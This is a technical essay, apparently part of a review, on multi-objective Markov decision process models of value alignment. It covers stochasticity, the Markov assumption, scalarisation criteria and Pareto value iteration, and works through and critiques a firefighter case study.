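The translation can also produce more obligations than anyone intended. A deterministic policy picks one action in every state, so as a protocol it makes that action obligatory and forbids all the others, even if another action would have aligned equally well with every value. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, argued that doctors would be reluctant to accept such prescriptive advice. They proposed giving the user a set of allowed actions to choose from in each state. In their experiment on a web navigation task, people given such hints did better than both people without hints and the computer alone.

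A set of allowed actions is close to an ordinary list of norms, while a policy also specifies how often each action is taken. If the list allows both actions in *unready*, firefighters could prepare first at any rate, so their alignment with professionalism could be anything from −0.3 to 0.5 at γ = 0.5. A policy with q = 0.7 fixes that alignment at 0.26 and their alignment with proximity at 0.255. These figures describe a crew that prepares first in 70% of such cases. A crew that treats "0.7" as mild encouragement and always prepares will have a different alignment.

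Milani Fard and Pineau handled the missing frequencies by calculating the worst return the allowed choices could produce. With several values, the worst cases may come from different choices. In the fire, going straight in gives the lowest alignment with professionalism, −0.3, while preparing first gives the lowest alignment with proximity, 0.15. The pair (−0.3, 0.15) is a valid guarantee for each value separately, but no way of following the list produces both numbers at once.

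Probabilities for single actions also leave out norms about the order of events. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) describes a home care robot that should give medication after breakfast, except on fasting days. A protocol can express this only if each state records whether breakfast has happened and whether it is a fasting day. Makarova and Abbas instead write norms as logical formulas about whole courses of behaviour, for example that the agent reaches its goal and avoids a pit with probability at least 0.5. Their program looks for a policy with a high reward among those that satisfy the formula. They therefore specify the norms before computing a policy, whereas Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compute a policy from the scores and read the norms off its probabilities.

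A protocol cannot represent norms that change what an action does, because it only redistributes probability among the actions a world already contains. Under a 20% income tax, as Sierra and colleagues model it, receiving a salary leads to a different state, with less money. To compare two tax rules, a modeller has to build a separate process for each and compare their Pareto fronts. New permissions can open up paths, as Osman and colleagues write, but within a fixed model this works only if the transitions already exist and an earlier prohibition had set their probability to 0.

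## What determinism and the Markov property contribute

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove Lemma 1 and Theorem 1 for worlds that have the Markov property, a condition they call Assumption 1:

P(next state is s′ | present state and action, all earlier states and actions)

= P(next state is s′ | present state and action).

In a deterministic world, a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state, so every deterministic world has the Markov property. For example, if preparing in the *unready* state always leads to the *ready* state, then the probability of reaching *ready* is 1 whatever happened before.

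Determinism is sufficient for the Markov property but not necessary. Ding (2022), in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, gives chess as an example of a deterministic environment and blackjack as a stochastic one, since nobody knows which card comes next. Blackjack would still have the Markov property if the dealer drew every card from a freshly shuffled full deck. If dealt cards stay out of the deck, they change the odds of the next card, so a state that records only the present hands is not enough to determine those odds.

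### A list of successors without probabilities

Assumption 1 concerns probabilities, which the transition set T does not contain. In a deterministic world, T still determines all of them, but in any other world it is consistent with infinitely many sets of probabilities. The Markov property does not reduce these to one, because it requires only that the probabilities do not depend on the past. The description of the transition function in Lemma 1 as "determined by the transition set" is therefore true only in the deterministic case.

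The missing numbers can change the verdict completely. Suppose that entering the building leads either to a rescue, which scores +1 for proximity, or to an injury on the stairs, which scores −1. If the rescue has probability p, the expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

As p runs from 0 to 1, this takes every value from −1 to +1. It is 0.8 when p is 0.9 and −0.6 when p is 0.2. If waiting outside scores 0, entering is better for proximity in the first case and worse in the second, even though the states, actions, arrows and scores are the same.

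Theorem 1 still holds. The definition of protocol alignment already uses path probabilities, so whatever table the modeller supplies appears on both sides of the equation. But the set of Pareto-optimal protocols is not determined until someone supplies a table.

### Filling in the table

The simplest repair is to allow only one successor per action, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do in their firefighter model. In that model, evacuating a resident always succeeds, and it always lowers the firefighter's health by one level if visibility is poor, the equipment is not ready and the fire is at least moderate. The episode begins under these conditions with the firefighter in perfect health, so two immediate evacuations leave the firefighter moderately injured and a third leaves them incapacitated. A program that plans with this model can schedule two unprotected rescues and stop before the third,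 which no real crew could do. Replacing the risk of injury with a fixed loss of health matters particularly for professionalism, which the brigade defines partly as avoiding risky tactics.

In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) list determinism among the main limitations of their formalism, which builds on the model of Sierra and colleagues. They note that real environments are often stochastic and non-Markovian, and suggest adding transition probabilities or using models in which the agent sees only part of the state.

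Their worked example already contains probabilities, but their measure of alignment ignores them. A car is in one of three states: Safe, Unsafe or Accident. Driving fast takes it from Safe to Unsafe with probability 0.8 and from Unsafe to Accident with probability 0.6, and these changes score −0.2 and −0.4 for safety. Suppose that the car otherwise stays in its present state. Two steps of fast driving then produce four possible paths:

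| Path | Average score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe, Safe | 0 | 0.04 |
| Safe, Safe, Unsafe | −0.1 | 0.16 |
| Safe, Unsafe, Unsafe | −0.1 | 0.32 |
| Safe, Unsafe, Accident | −0.3 | 0.48 |

Barez and Torr give all paths equal weight, which makes the alignment −0.125 here. Weighting the paths by their probabilities gives −0.192, because the worst path is also the most likely. They report about −0.22 for fast driving but don't list the paths they used. They score slow driving at exactly 0, reasoning that the car stays Safe, but that result has a probability of only 0.9 in their table.

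A second repair is to include the probabilities in the model. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do this, and use chance to represent norm enforcement. An action that violates a norm leads to one state if someone detects and punishes the violation, and to another if nobody does. Their rewards depend only on the state and the action, so the violation itself scores the same either way, and detection matters only through its effect on later steps.

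In an invented example, a driver who takes a forbidden shortcut can expect a further total of 1.0 for efficiency if nobody notices and 0.2 if the police stop the car. The expected total is 0.92 with a 10% chance of detection and 0.6 with a 50% chance. If the legal route earns 0.8, extra patrols that raise the chance from 10% to 50% make it the more efficient choice. Extra patrols can therefore change which policies are undominated, even if nobody changes their mind about what efficiency means or how much it matters.

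When nobody can supply trustworthy probabilities, the modeller can specify a range of tables and judge each policy by the least favourable one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) introduces this approach. If the chance of a successful rescue lies somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, entering has an expected score of at least 0.2 for proximity and still beats waiting. If the chance could be anything, entering guarantees only −1, and waiting is better.

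Worst cases are harder to use with two values. Suppose that entering scores (1, −1) with unknown probability p and (−1, 1) otherwise. Its expected vector is (2p − 1, 1 − 2p). The two components add up to 0, so at least one is always 0 or higher, and an alternative that certainly scores (−0.2, −0.2) does not dominate entering for any p. A modeller who takes the worst case separately for each value would score entering as (−1, −1) and mistakenly discard it in favour of the alternative.

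### Averages and single outcomes

Even when everyone agrees on the probabilities, chance raises a question about conflicting values that does not arise with a single score. Suppose one plan has equal chances of yielding (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it always serves one value fully and the other not at all, while a second plan yields (0.45, 0.45) for certain. The first plan's expected vector is (0.5, 0.5), which is higher on both values, so the second plan is dominated and is not on the Pareto front. Yet someone who wants both values served to some degree on this occasion has good reason to choose the second plan, because the first always leaves one value unserved.

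The disagreement is about when to apply the utility function, the scalarisation that expresses the person's preferences. One can average the vectors first and then take the utility of the average, which the literature calls the scalarised expected return. Or one can take the utility of each outcome and then average, which is the expected scalarised return. If the utility is simply the lower of the two scores, the results are:

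| Criterion | Coin flip | Sure plan |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the expected vector | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Expected utility of the outcome | 0 | 0.45 |

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) explain in *It's a matter of timescale* that the two criteria agree whenever the utility is a weighted sum. With any two weights that add up to 1, the coin flip gets 0.5 and the sure plan gets 0.45 under both criteria.

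The average suits decisions that recur. Mertens and colleagues mention a company that processes large numbers of videos a day and cares about average power use and waiting times. Ding's example is a commuter who drives to work because driving is usually quick, despite the occasional accident. A patient goes through a treatment only once, so a good balance between cure and side effects averaged over other patients is of little use to them. A fire brigade is in both positions, because its commanders are responsible for many fires while the residents of the apartment block face only one.

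The construction judges protocols by their average results, since a protocol's alignment is an expected value. The 2023 paper *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* stresses that the Pareto front belongs to the first criterion because it is based on expected returns. This limits Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' justification for computing the front. They assume that the organisation's combining function is strictly increasing, and Roijers and colleagues confirm that the front is then a sufficient set of candidates. But this holds only when the function is applied to the expected vector. Suppose the decision-makers instead judge each outcome by the lower score plus a tenth of the sum, which is also a strictly increasing function. The coin flip then has an expected utility of 0.1 and the sure plan 0.54, so they would choose the sure plan, which the front leaves out.

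*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes and Verstraeten, 2021) proposes a different test for such cases, which compares whole distributions of outcomes. For a single score, one plan dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed any given threshold and more likely to exceed some. The sure plan always reaches 0.45 on the first value, while the coin flip does so only half the time. But the coin flip has an even chance of reaching 1, which the sure plan never does. Neither plan dominates the other, so both remain available.

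If both the environment and the policy are deterministic, each starting state leads to only one path, so the expected vector is the actual outcome. With a randomised policy, the two can differ even in a deterministic environment. The firefighter who tosses a coin at the door has an expected return of (0.2, 0.65), but every fire ends with either (1.0, 0.3) or (−0.6, 1.0).

Some decisions need more than one criterion. Mertens and colleagues describe a company in which three employees share three daily tasks involving toxic substances for a month. Harm rises steeply at around 25 units of exposure in a day and around 400 in a month. On an average day, the most toxic task exposes the most skilled employee to 17.5 units, the next to 28 and the least skilled to 56. Keeping everyone below 25 each day means always giving that task to the most skilled employee, who then accumulates about 525 units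 over the month. Sharing the task lowers that total but exposes a colleague to more than 25 units on the days they do it. Mertens and colleagues found that judging exposure by the day, by the month or by the long-run average led to different schedules, and they argue that the field lacks methods for considering all three together.

### Why programs learn the wrong policy

Chance can also make a good policy harder to find. The standard demonstration is a small problem called Space Traders, which goes back to *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A ship carries goods from planet A to planet B and then returns with the payment. For each leg it can take one of three routes, which differ in their chance of success and their average time:

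| Route | Success on each leg | Time from A to B | Time from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 1.00 | 12 | 10 |
| Direct | 0.90 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The aim is to find the fastest policy with an overall success rate of at least 0.88. Of the nine policies that use a fixed route for each leg, the best is to go out directly and return indirectly. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units on average.

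*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) reports 20 runs of an experiment in which a standard learning program took 20,000 practice trips. The program ended on the best policy in one run. In 13 runs it ended on the policy of going out indirectly and returning directly, which also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9 units, so the best policy dominates it. Random results during practice accounted for some of the variation between runs. When the researchers removed this noise by gradually reducing the size of the program's updates to zero, the program ended on the dominated policy in all 20 runs.

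The program goes wrong because it chooses one leg at a time. At planet B, it compares the return routes. Teleporting succeeds too rarely, while the direct route meets the threshold and is faster than the indirect one, so the program chooses the direct route. But the success rate of the whole trip is the product of the rates for the two legs, and two direct legs succeed only 81% of the time. The right choice at B depends on how often ships fail to reach B, which the program ignores.

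Ding and colleagues tried three remedies:

| Method | Runs ending on the best policy, of 20 | With updates reduced to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Standard program | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty for every failed leg | 10 | 20 |
| Statistics on all trips, including failed ones | 15 | 20 |
| Committing to a whole policy before departure | 14 | 20 |

The first two remedies failed when the researchers changed the problem. When they added a stop on the direct route from A to B, the penalty no longer led the program to the best policy in any run. When they swapped the time costs of the two legs, so that a different policy became the best, the program with the statistics never found it. Committing to a whole policy avoids the fault but requires comparing every policy. Space Traders has 3² = 9 policies. The firefighter model, with 5 actions and 400 states, has up to 5⁴⁰⁰, a number with 280 digits.

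These results concern programs that choose state by state with a threshold already in place. They do not contradict Theorem 1, which does not cover how to find a policy. Computing the whole front first avoids the threshold, but recovering a policy from its return vector is also harder when the process is stochastic.

The "best" policy is also best only if randomising is banned. Suppose the ship teleports to B with probability 0.65, goes there indirectly with probability 0.35, and always returns indirectly. Its overall success rate is 0.65 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.9025 and its average time is 13.225. This policy is better than the "best" one on both measures, and it belongs in the comparison because protocols may contain probabilities. Whether it is acceptable depends on whether the 0.88 threshold applies to the fleet or to each crew, since most crews would set out on a journey with an 85% chance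 of success.

### Writing a text and holding a conversation

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, count language models among the main applications of multi-objective methods to plural values, with separate scores for qualities such as honesty and safety. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the usual formulation, which *CPGD* (2025) sets out, the state is the prompt and the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The environment appends that token to the state, so it "transitions deterministically". All the randomness is in the policy's choice of token. The environment is therefore strictly deterministic and meets Assumption 1.

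Once a user answers, this is no longer true. *A Mixture-of-Expert Approach to RL-based Dialogue Management* (2022) uses the transition probabilities to model the user's response to what the program wrote. In the car negotiation task in *LMRL Gym* (2023), the policy produces the seller's words and the environment produces the buyer's.

When a medical chatbot gives several patients the same explanation of an operation's risks, one may consent, another may refuse and a third may ask for a second opinion. If the scores for beneficence depend on what happens next, the expected alignment of the explanation depends on how often patients react in each way. The modeller then needs a model of patients as well as a grounding for the values.

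A developer can restore determinism by treating each reply as a complete episode. The *CPGD* paper notes that if the whole response counts as one action in a single exchange, the model needs no transition probabilities. However, nothing that happens after the reply then affects its score. A reassuring half-truth would be judged on its wording alone, even if it led a patient to skip a check-up.

### Adding the past to the state

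Where the Markov property is missing, including the history in the state can provide it. In a conversation, the last token alone is a poor guide to the next one, but *LMRL Gym* points out that joining all the previous tokens produces a Markovian state. *ATPO* (2026) does the same for medical dialogue, where the state is the entire conversation up to the patient's latest question.

This works for any process with well-defined probabilities. If the present state contains the whole past, both sides of the equation in Assumption 1 use the same information and must be equal. The assumption therefore restricts how the modeller describes the world more than it restricts the world itself. The same goes for policies that depend on the past, since "memory can always be encoded into the state space", as Mertens and colleagues put it.

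Using full histories as states greatly increases the number of states. In the firefighter model, ten decisions with five options each can produce up to 5¹⁰ histories, or nearly 9.8 million, compared with 400 states in the original model. A full history also never occurs twice within an episode, so a program learns little about one state from visiting another unless it can generalise between similar histories. According to the 2022 paper on dialogue management, the resulting problem is intractable even with a medium-sized vocabulary.

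The state stays smaller if it includes only the part of the past that matters. Suppose the smoke at the door thickens with each failed attempt to enter, so that the chance of having to turn back rises from 30% to 60%. Adding a counter for failed attempts is then enough, but the modeller has to know that attempts matter, and the crew has to keep count. With the chatbot, even a complete transcript omits much about the patient, such as whether they are frightened. The transition probabilities then average over everyone who might have produced that transcript, and they go out of date if a different group of patients starts using the chatbot.

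The best policy may need memory even when the process has the Markov property. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example in which an agent first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, then chooses between the same two rewards. The utility of an episode is the lower of the two totals. An agent that remembers the first reward chooses the opposite one and always finishes with (4, 4), for a utility of 4. An agent without this memory chooses the same reward again half the time, finishing with (8, 0) or (0, 8) and a utility of 0, so its average utility is 2.

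If the agent without memory picks its second reward by tossing a coin, its expected vector is also (4, 4). The two policies are therefore at the same point on the Pareto front, although one serves both objectives equally in every episode and the other neglects one of them entirely in half the episodes. Neither rescaling the rewards to the range from −1 to +1 nor discounting them distinguishes the policies. Decision-makers who choose a protocol by its alignment alone, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues propose, could not tell the two apart.

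The usual remedy is to add the rewards received so far to the state. This is unnecessary in a fully deterministic environment, where the state already determines what the agent has received. Vamplew and Foale point out that in other environments the agent must keep receiving rewards after training, because its choices depend on the running total. Robots often learn using thermal cameras or motion sensors that measure their success, and these may be too expensive to install wherever the robots work. With human values, the difficulty of continuing to supply rewards depends on the grounding. A computer can calculate the firefighter scores from the fire, the equipment and the action, as long as it can observe them. If people had to judge whether each explanation to a patient was honest, they would have to keep doing so after training.

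A learned estimate of the rewards can replace the missing scores, but it may not capture what happened on a particular occasion. In the example, the estimate for the first step would always be (2, 2), the average of the two possibilities, so the agent would have to guess again and would get an average utility of 2. Vamplew and Foale add an option that always yields (3, 3). An agent that has to rely on the estimate should take this option, but one that can observe its rewards should ignore it, since it can get 4 every time. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend also using the estimated rewards during training whenever the real ones will be missing later.

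## Computing the undominated policies: a firefighting example

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the construction on a simulation of the apartment fire. The model is small enough to check by hand, and checking it shows that the printed rules and the reported numbers do not match in several places.

### The model and its scores

Each state has five features: the fire's intensity (none, low, moderate, high or severe), the number of residents inside (0 to 4), whether the equipment is ready, whether visibility is good, and the firefighter's condition (perfect health, slightly injured, moderately injured or incapacitated). That makes 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 400 states. Every episode starts with a moderate fire, four residents inside, unready equipment, poor visibility and a firefighter in perfect health. It ends when the building is empty and the fire is out, or when the firefighter is incapacitated.

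The model has five actions, each with one guaranteed result. Evacuating brings out one resident. Containing lowers the fire by one level, and aggressive suppression lowers it by two. "Coordinate with other agencies", called "prepare equipment" in later versions of the model, makes the equipment ready. "Assess and plan" makes visibility good. When the fire is at least moderate, suppression also lowers the firefighter's health by one level if the equipment isn't ready or visibility isn't good, while evacuation does so only if both conditions hold.

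In the table of scores, f is the level of the fire and v stands for visibility.

| Action | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate a resident | 1 − 0.2f − 0.1v, but never below 0 | 1 |
| Contain the fire | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Suppress aggressively | 0.6 (0.3 without equipment) | 0.5 |
| Prepare equipment | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Assess and plan | 1 | −0.5 |

Both values score −1 for a pointless action, such as evacuating an empty building, fighting a fire that is already out or preparing equipment that is ready. They also score −1 for any step that incapacitates the firefighter.

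Under these rules, the fire does not grow and waiting does not harm residents. Apart from the small penalties for preparing and assessing, the only reason to hurry is the discount factor of 0.7, which reduces the value of a rescue by 30% for each step of delay.

### Evaluating one protocol

Before computing any front, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues evaluated a cautious protocol. The firefighter must first assess the situation, then contain the fire until it is out, and only then evacuate the residents. This takes eight steps: one assessment, three containments and four evacuations. The discounted totals are

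professionalism: 1 + 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343) + 0.9 × (0.240 + 0.168 + 0.118 + 0.082) = 2.77

proximity: −0.5 + 0.2 × (0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343) + 1 × (0.240 + 0.168 + 0.118 + 0.082) = 0.41.

Multiplying by 1 − γ = 0.3 gives an alignment of 0.83 with professionalism and 0.12 with proximity, as reported.

These figures show that the program starts the fire at level 3, since the firefighter needs three containments to put it out. If the levels were counted from 0 for no fire, a moderate fire would be level 2, and the protocol would need only two containments and score (0.82, 0.18). Tables that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues published for a 2026 version of the model place "moderate or worse" at level 3 and above and "severe" at level 5, whereas five levels counted from 0 would end at 4.

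The other concerns visibility. In the paper's prose, the term −0.1v is a reduction for poor visibility, and Osman and colleagues likewise describe evacuation as fully professional when there is no fire and knowledge of the situation is good. The program instead scores an evacuation slightly lower when visibility is good. Each evacuation here scores 0.9, although the fire is out and the firefighter has already assessed the situation, and the formula gives 0.9 only if v is 1 when visibility is good. If v were 1 when visibility is poor, each evacuation would score 1 and the protocol's alignment with professionalism would be 0.85. The 2026 tables have the same reversal.

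If the firefighter skips the cautious protocol's assessment and starts containing the fire at once, alignment with professionalism falls from 0.83 to 0.79, while alignment with proximity rises from 0.12 to 0.39. The assessment has a direct proximity score of −0.5 and also delays everything after it by one step. An organisation that requires firefighters to assess first might reconsider on seeing this trade-off. It might instead decide that the model undervalues the assessment, because in the model poor visibility does no harm as long as the firefighter only contains the fire.

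### Working backwards with sets of vectors

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used Pareto value iteration, a method that goes back to work by D. J. White in 1982, to find all undominated protocols. Ordinary value iteration, which handles a single reward, stores the best total found so far for each state. It repeatedly updates this total by trying each action, adding its reward to γ times the total stored for the next state, and keeping the largest result. With several rewards there may be no largest result, so Pareto value iteration stores a set of vectors for each state and removes only the dominated ones.

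In one state near the end of a rescue, the fire is at level 1, one resident remains, the equipment is ready and visibility is good. The firefighter has two useful tasks left and can do them in either order.

If the firefighter evacuates the resident first, only the fire remains. The set stored for that next state is {(0.8, 0.2), (0.6, 0.5)}, for containment and suppression. Evacuating now scores (0.7, 1), so this action contributes two vectors:

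(0.7, 1) + 0.7 × (0.8, 0.2) = (1.26, 1.14)

(0.7, 1) + 0.7 × (0.6, 0.5) = (1.12, 1.35).

If the firefighter puts the fire out first, the next state has one vector, (0.9, 1), for the evacuation that follows. Containing and then evacuating gives (1.43, 0.90), and suppressing and then evacuating gives (1.23, 1.20).

The two remaining actions, preparing and assessing, score (−1, −1) in this state and leave it unchanged. The vectors they produce are far worse than the other four on both values, so the program removes them. It keeps the other four plans because none dominates another, and uses them in the calculation for the states that lead to this one.

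When an action can lead to several next states, the method has to combine their sets of vectors. Roijers, Röpke and colleagues (2021) give the general step in *On Following Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Planning and Reinforcement Learning*. One picks a vector from each next state's set, multiplies each vector by the probability of reaching its state, and adds up the results. After repeating this for every combination of picks, one removes the dominated sums, multiplies the rest by γ, and adds the immediate reward.

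In the firefighter model, the method converged after four iterations and found 50 undominated vectors for the starting state. Four is surprisingly few. If each pass over the states used only the sets from the previous pass, it would look just one action further ahead each time, and a complete rescue takes at least six actions. The program therefore presumably used newly calculated sets within the same pass. If it went through the states in order of increasing fire and occupancy, only preparing and assessing would lead to states it had not yet updated. Three passes would then be enough, and a fourth would confirm that nothing had changed. (This ignores fires severe enough to ruin the equipment, after which the firefighter has to prepare it again.)

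### Recovering the protocol from its vector

Pareto value iteration outputs a list of achievable vectors, but not the policies that achieve them. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suppose that the decision-makers choose the vector with the most proximity, which has an alignment of (0.48, 0.74). The program must then compute a policy for the firefighter that achieves this vector.

This step, called policy tracking, uses the Bellman equation in reverse. In a deterministic world, it subtracts each action's reward from the chosen vector, divides by γ, and checks whether the result is in the set stored for the next state.

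In the small example, suppose the decision-makers chose (1.12, 1.35). Subtracting the evacuation score (0.7, 1) leaves (0.42, 0.35), and dividing by 0.7 gives (0.6, 0.5). That vector is in the next state's set and corresponds to suppression, so the plan is to evacuate and then suppress. The same calculation with containment as the first action gives about (0.46, 1.64), which is not in the set for the state that containment leads to.

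Rounding makes exact matches unreliable, so the program chooses the action with the smallest mismatch. At the start of the full model, the mismatches were 0 for evacuation, 0.21 for suppression, 0.60 for containment, 0.69 for preparing equipment and 1.06 for assessing. The chosen protocol therefore begins with an evacuation.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do not list the remaining actions. One plan that gives the reported figures is to evacuate one resident, suppress the fire from level 3 to level 1, evacuate the other three residents, and contain the remaining fire. With v = 0 for poor visibility, this plan's alignment is (0.481, 0.737). The first two actions each injure the firefighter, who finishes moderately injured.

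Under the printed scores, this plan does not quite maximize proximity. Replacing the final containment with suppression raises proximity to 0.752 and lowers professionalism to 0.456. Since (0.48, 0.74) was supposed to have the maximum proximity, the program probably differs from the printed rules in some other detail.

The later description by Osman and colleagues changes the outcome much more. In it, a firefighter who evacuates residents loses one level of health if the equipment or the knowledge of the situation is lacking, and another if the fire is moderate or worse. Read literally, this rule means that the opening evacuation takes the firefighter from perfect health to moderately injured, and the suppression that follows incapacitates them. The plan would then score −1 for both values at its second step and rescue one resident instead of four. Although the states, actions and scores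 are almost unchanged, the different injury rule makes the most community-minded protocol one of the worst.

Tracking also determines only part of a protocol. A protocol is supposed to cover every state, but in a deterministic world with one starting state, a plan of six actions passes through only six states where the firefighter has to choose. The chosen vector doesn't determine what to do in the other states. If a firefighter misremembers the protocol and prepares the equipment first, the organisation has to choose again from the vectors stored for the resulting state.

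### Why chance makes tracking harder

When actions have random outcomes, the vector left after subtracting the first reward is an average over several next states. The program must find which vector to follow in each of those states, and considering them one at a time can give the wrong answer.

Roijers and colleagues show this with an example that has no discounting. A decision-maker has chosen the vector (5, 5). The first action gives no reward and leads with equal probability to one of two states. The available vectors are (10, 0) and (4, 4) in the first state, and (0, 10) and (4, 4) in the second. A program that keeps (5, 5) as its target picks (4, 4) in both states, because that is the closest match. Its average is then (4, 4), which is worse than (5, 5) on both objectives. The correct choice is (10, 0) in the first state and (0, 10) in the second, because only these average to (5, 5).

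The program must therefore choose the vectors for all possible next states together. With A actions, up to P stored vectors for each action and X possible next states, there can be (A × P)^X combinations. For five actions with 50 vectors each, two possible next states give up to 62,500 combinations, and four give up to about 3.9 billion. The program has to repeat the search at every step while someone waits for advice.

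Roijers and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce this work. One is a heuristic search, which starts from a random combination and improves it one next state at a time. The other is to have the planning program record which vectors it combines to produce each result. The researchers trained a small neural network on such records to predict the vector to follow next. In a model as small as the firefighter one, a plain table of the records would also work.

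The difficulty does not arise in the firefighter model because each action has only one possible result. Osman and colleagues describe the fire's intensity as evolving stochastically, but the rules they list are deterministic. If a later version added random flare-ups, the fire could have any of several intensities after the first evacuation, and the action recommended at each intensity would depend on those recommended at the others.

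### Protocols that involve a coin toss

The number 50 depends on an unstated restriction. Pareto value iteration compares only plans that choose one definite action at each step. Roijers and colleagues state this for their version of the method, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues allow protocols to contain probabilities, so protocols that randomise also count as competitors.

Randomizing between plans can remove vectors from the front. For example, a fair coin toss between plans with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5) on average. This dominates a third plan with (0.4, 0.4), although neither of the first two plans does so alone.

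The same thing happens to the cautious protocol. On the printed scores, and with v coded as in the program, no deterministic protocol dominates its alignment of (0.832, 0.124), so it belongs on the deterministic front. Two other protocols on that front are:

| Protocol | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Assess, contain three times, evacuate three residents, prepare equipment, evacuate the last resident | 0.838 | 0.115 |
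| Contain three times, evacuate four residents | 0.786 | 0.392 |

A firefighter who follows the first protocol with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1 has an average alignment of (0.833, 0.142), which is higher than the cautious protocol's on both values. The mixture is also a protocol under the paper's definition, because the firefighter only has to randomize in the starting state, assessing with probability 0.9 and containing with probability 0.1, and the two plans never pass through the same state after that. So the cautious protocol, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use as their example of evaluation, is not Pareto-optimal by their definition.

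In the first protocol in the table, the firefighter prepares the equipment after the fire is out, while the last resident waits inside. This strange order gives the protocol the highest alignment with professionalism that the printed scores allow. Preparing earns 0.5 whenever the equipment is not ready, even if no one needs it, and the firefighter has to collect this reward before the last evacuation ends the episode. A trainer who looked only at the vector (0.84, 0.11) would not notice that the resident is kept waiting.

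Randomising also adds infinitely many vectors to the front, as in the three-state fire. Every mixture of two neighbouring corner vectors lies on the straight line between them, and no protocol dominates any point on that line. The model's full front is therefore a chain of line segments. A program can describe it by listing the corners, and this list may be much shorter than the deterministic front. *Efficient Methods for Multi-Objective Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Roijers, 2015) calls such a list the convex coverage set. The list is enough when policies may be random or when the decision-makers rank vectors by a weighted sum, and it is usually much easier to compute than the Pareto front.

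Whether a fire service should use the shorter list depends on whether it will accept a randomized protocol. An instruction to assess first in nine fires out of ten is hard to justify to the residents of the tenth building, and a mixture is better only on average. If the service wants definite instructions, it should compute the deterministic front and define a Pareto-optimal protocol by comparison with other deterministic protocols only.

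### Five policies in a later version

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used the firefighter model again in their 2026 study of the value systems of societies. They report five policies that form the convex part of the Pareto front, meaning its corners. It is tempting to conclude that only five of the original 50 protocols are corners, but the two models have different settings:

| Setting | 2025 model | 2026 model |
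|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.7 | 1 (no discounting) |
| Proximity score for suppression | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Time limit | none | 50 steps |
| Method | Pareto value iteration | learning with 50 evenly spaced pairs of weights |
| Reported result | 50 undominated vectors | 5 corner policies |

The 2026 front is easy to work out by hand. Without discounting, a rescue counts the same whenever it happens. Evacuating someone while the fire is still burning adds nothing to proximity and scores lower on professionalism, so every undominated policy puts the fire out first. The remaining choices are how to fight the fire, whether to prepare the equipment and whether to assess the situation. Starting from level 3, these choices lead to seven undominated vectors, five of which are corners:

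| Fighting the fire | Prepare equipment? | Assess? | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress twice | no | no | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Suppress twice | yes | no | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Contain twice, suppress once | yes | no | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Contain twice, suppress once | yes | yes | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| Contain three times | yes | yes | 7.8 | 4.0 |

The numbers exceed 1 because they are plain totals. The other two undominated vectors are (5.9, 5.1) and (6.8, 4.6), and mixtures of the corners dominate both. For example, following the second policy in the table with probability 0.8 and the third with probability 0.2 gives (5.9, 5.24).

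A published hypervolume confirms these five vectors. Hypervolume is a common summary of a front, and for two objectives it is the area of all the points that some policy on the front matches or exceeds. Measured from (0, 0), the five vectors in the table have a hypervolume of 40.52, the same value that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report for the front their program learned.

The match also shows that the reversed visibility score, a sign error in one small term, rewards the firefighter for assessing the building late. The last two policies reach 7.6 and 7.8 only if the firefighter postpones the assessment until the fire is out and one resident is left. Assessing at the beginning would lower the score of all four evacuations by 0.1 each, instead of only the last, and the hypervolume would then be 39.17.

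Most of the drop from 50 vectors to five comes from removing discounting, not from keeping only the corners. Without discounting, the deterministic front has only seven vectors, or six if suppression keeps its 2025 proximity score of 0.5. Discounting produces many more because it makes the order of the actions matter. In the earlier example with one resident and a fire at level 1, four plans were undominated with γ = 0.7, but only the two that put the fire out first remain with γ = 1. An organisation that receives 50 options may think it faces 50 different compromises between its values, when many of them are the same actions in a different order.

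### How the cost grows

A computer can easily handle 400 states, but each added feature multiplies that number. In a paper on learning the value systems of individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues added the floor the firefighter is on and two actions for moving between floors, which raised the model to 1,200 states and seven actions. Adding a second firefighter to the original model would multiply the 400 states by 2 × 4, for that firefighter's equipment and health, to give 3,200, and the two firefighters would have 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of actions. Osman and colleagues used one firefighter partly to keep the computation manageable.

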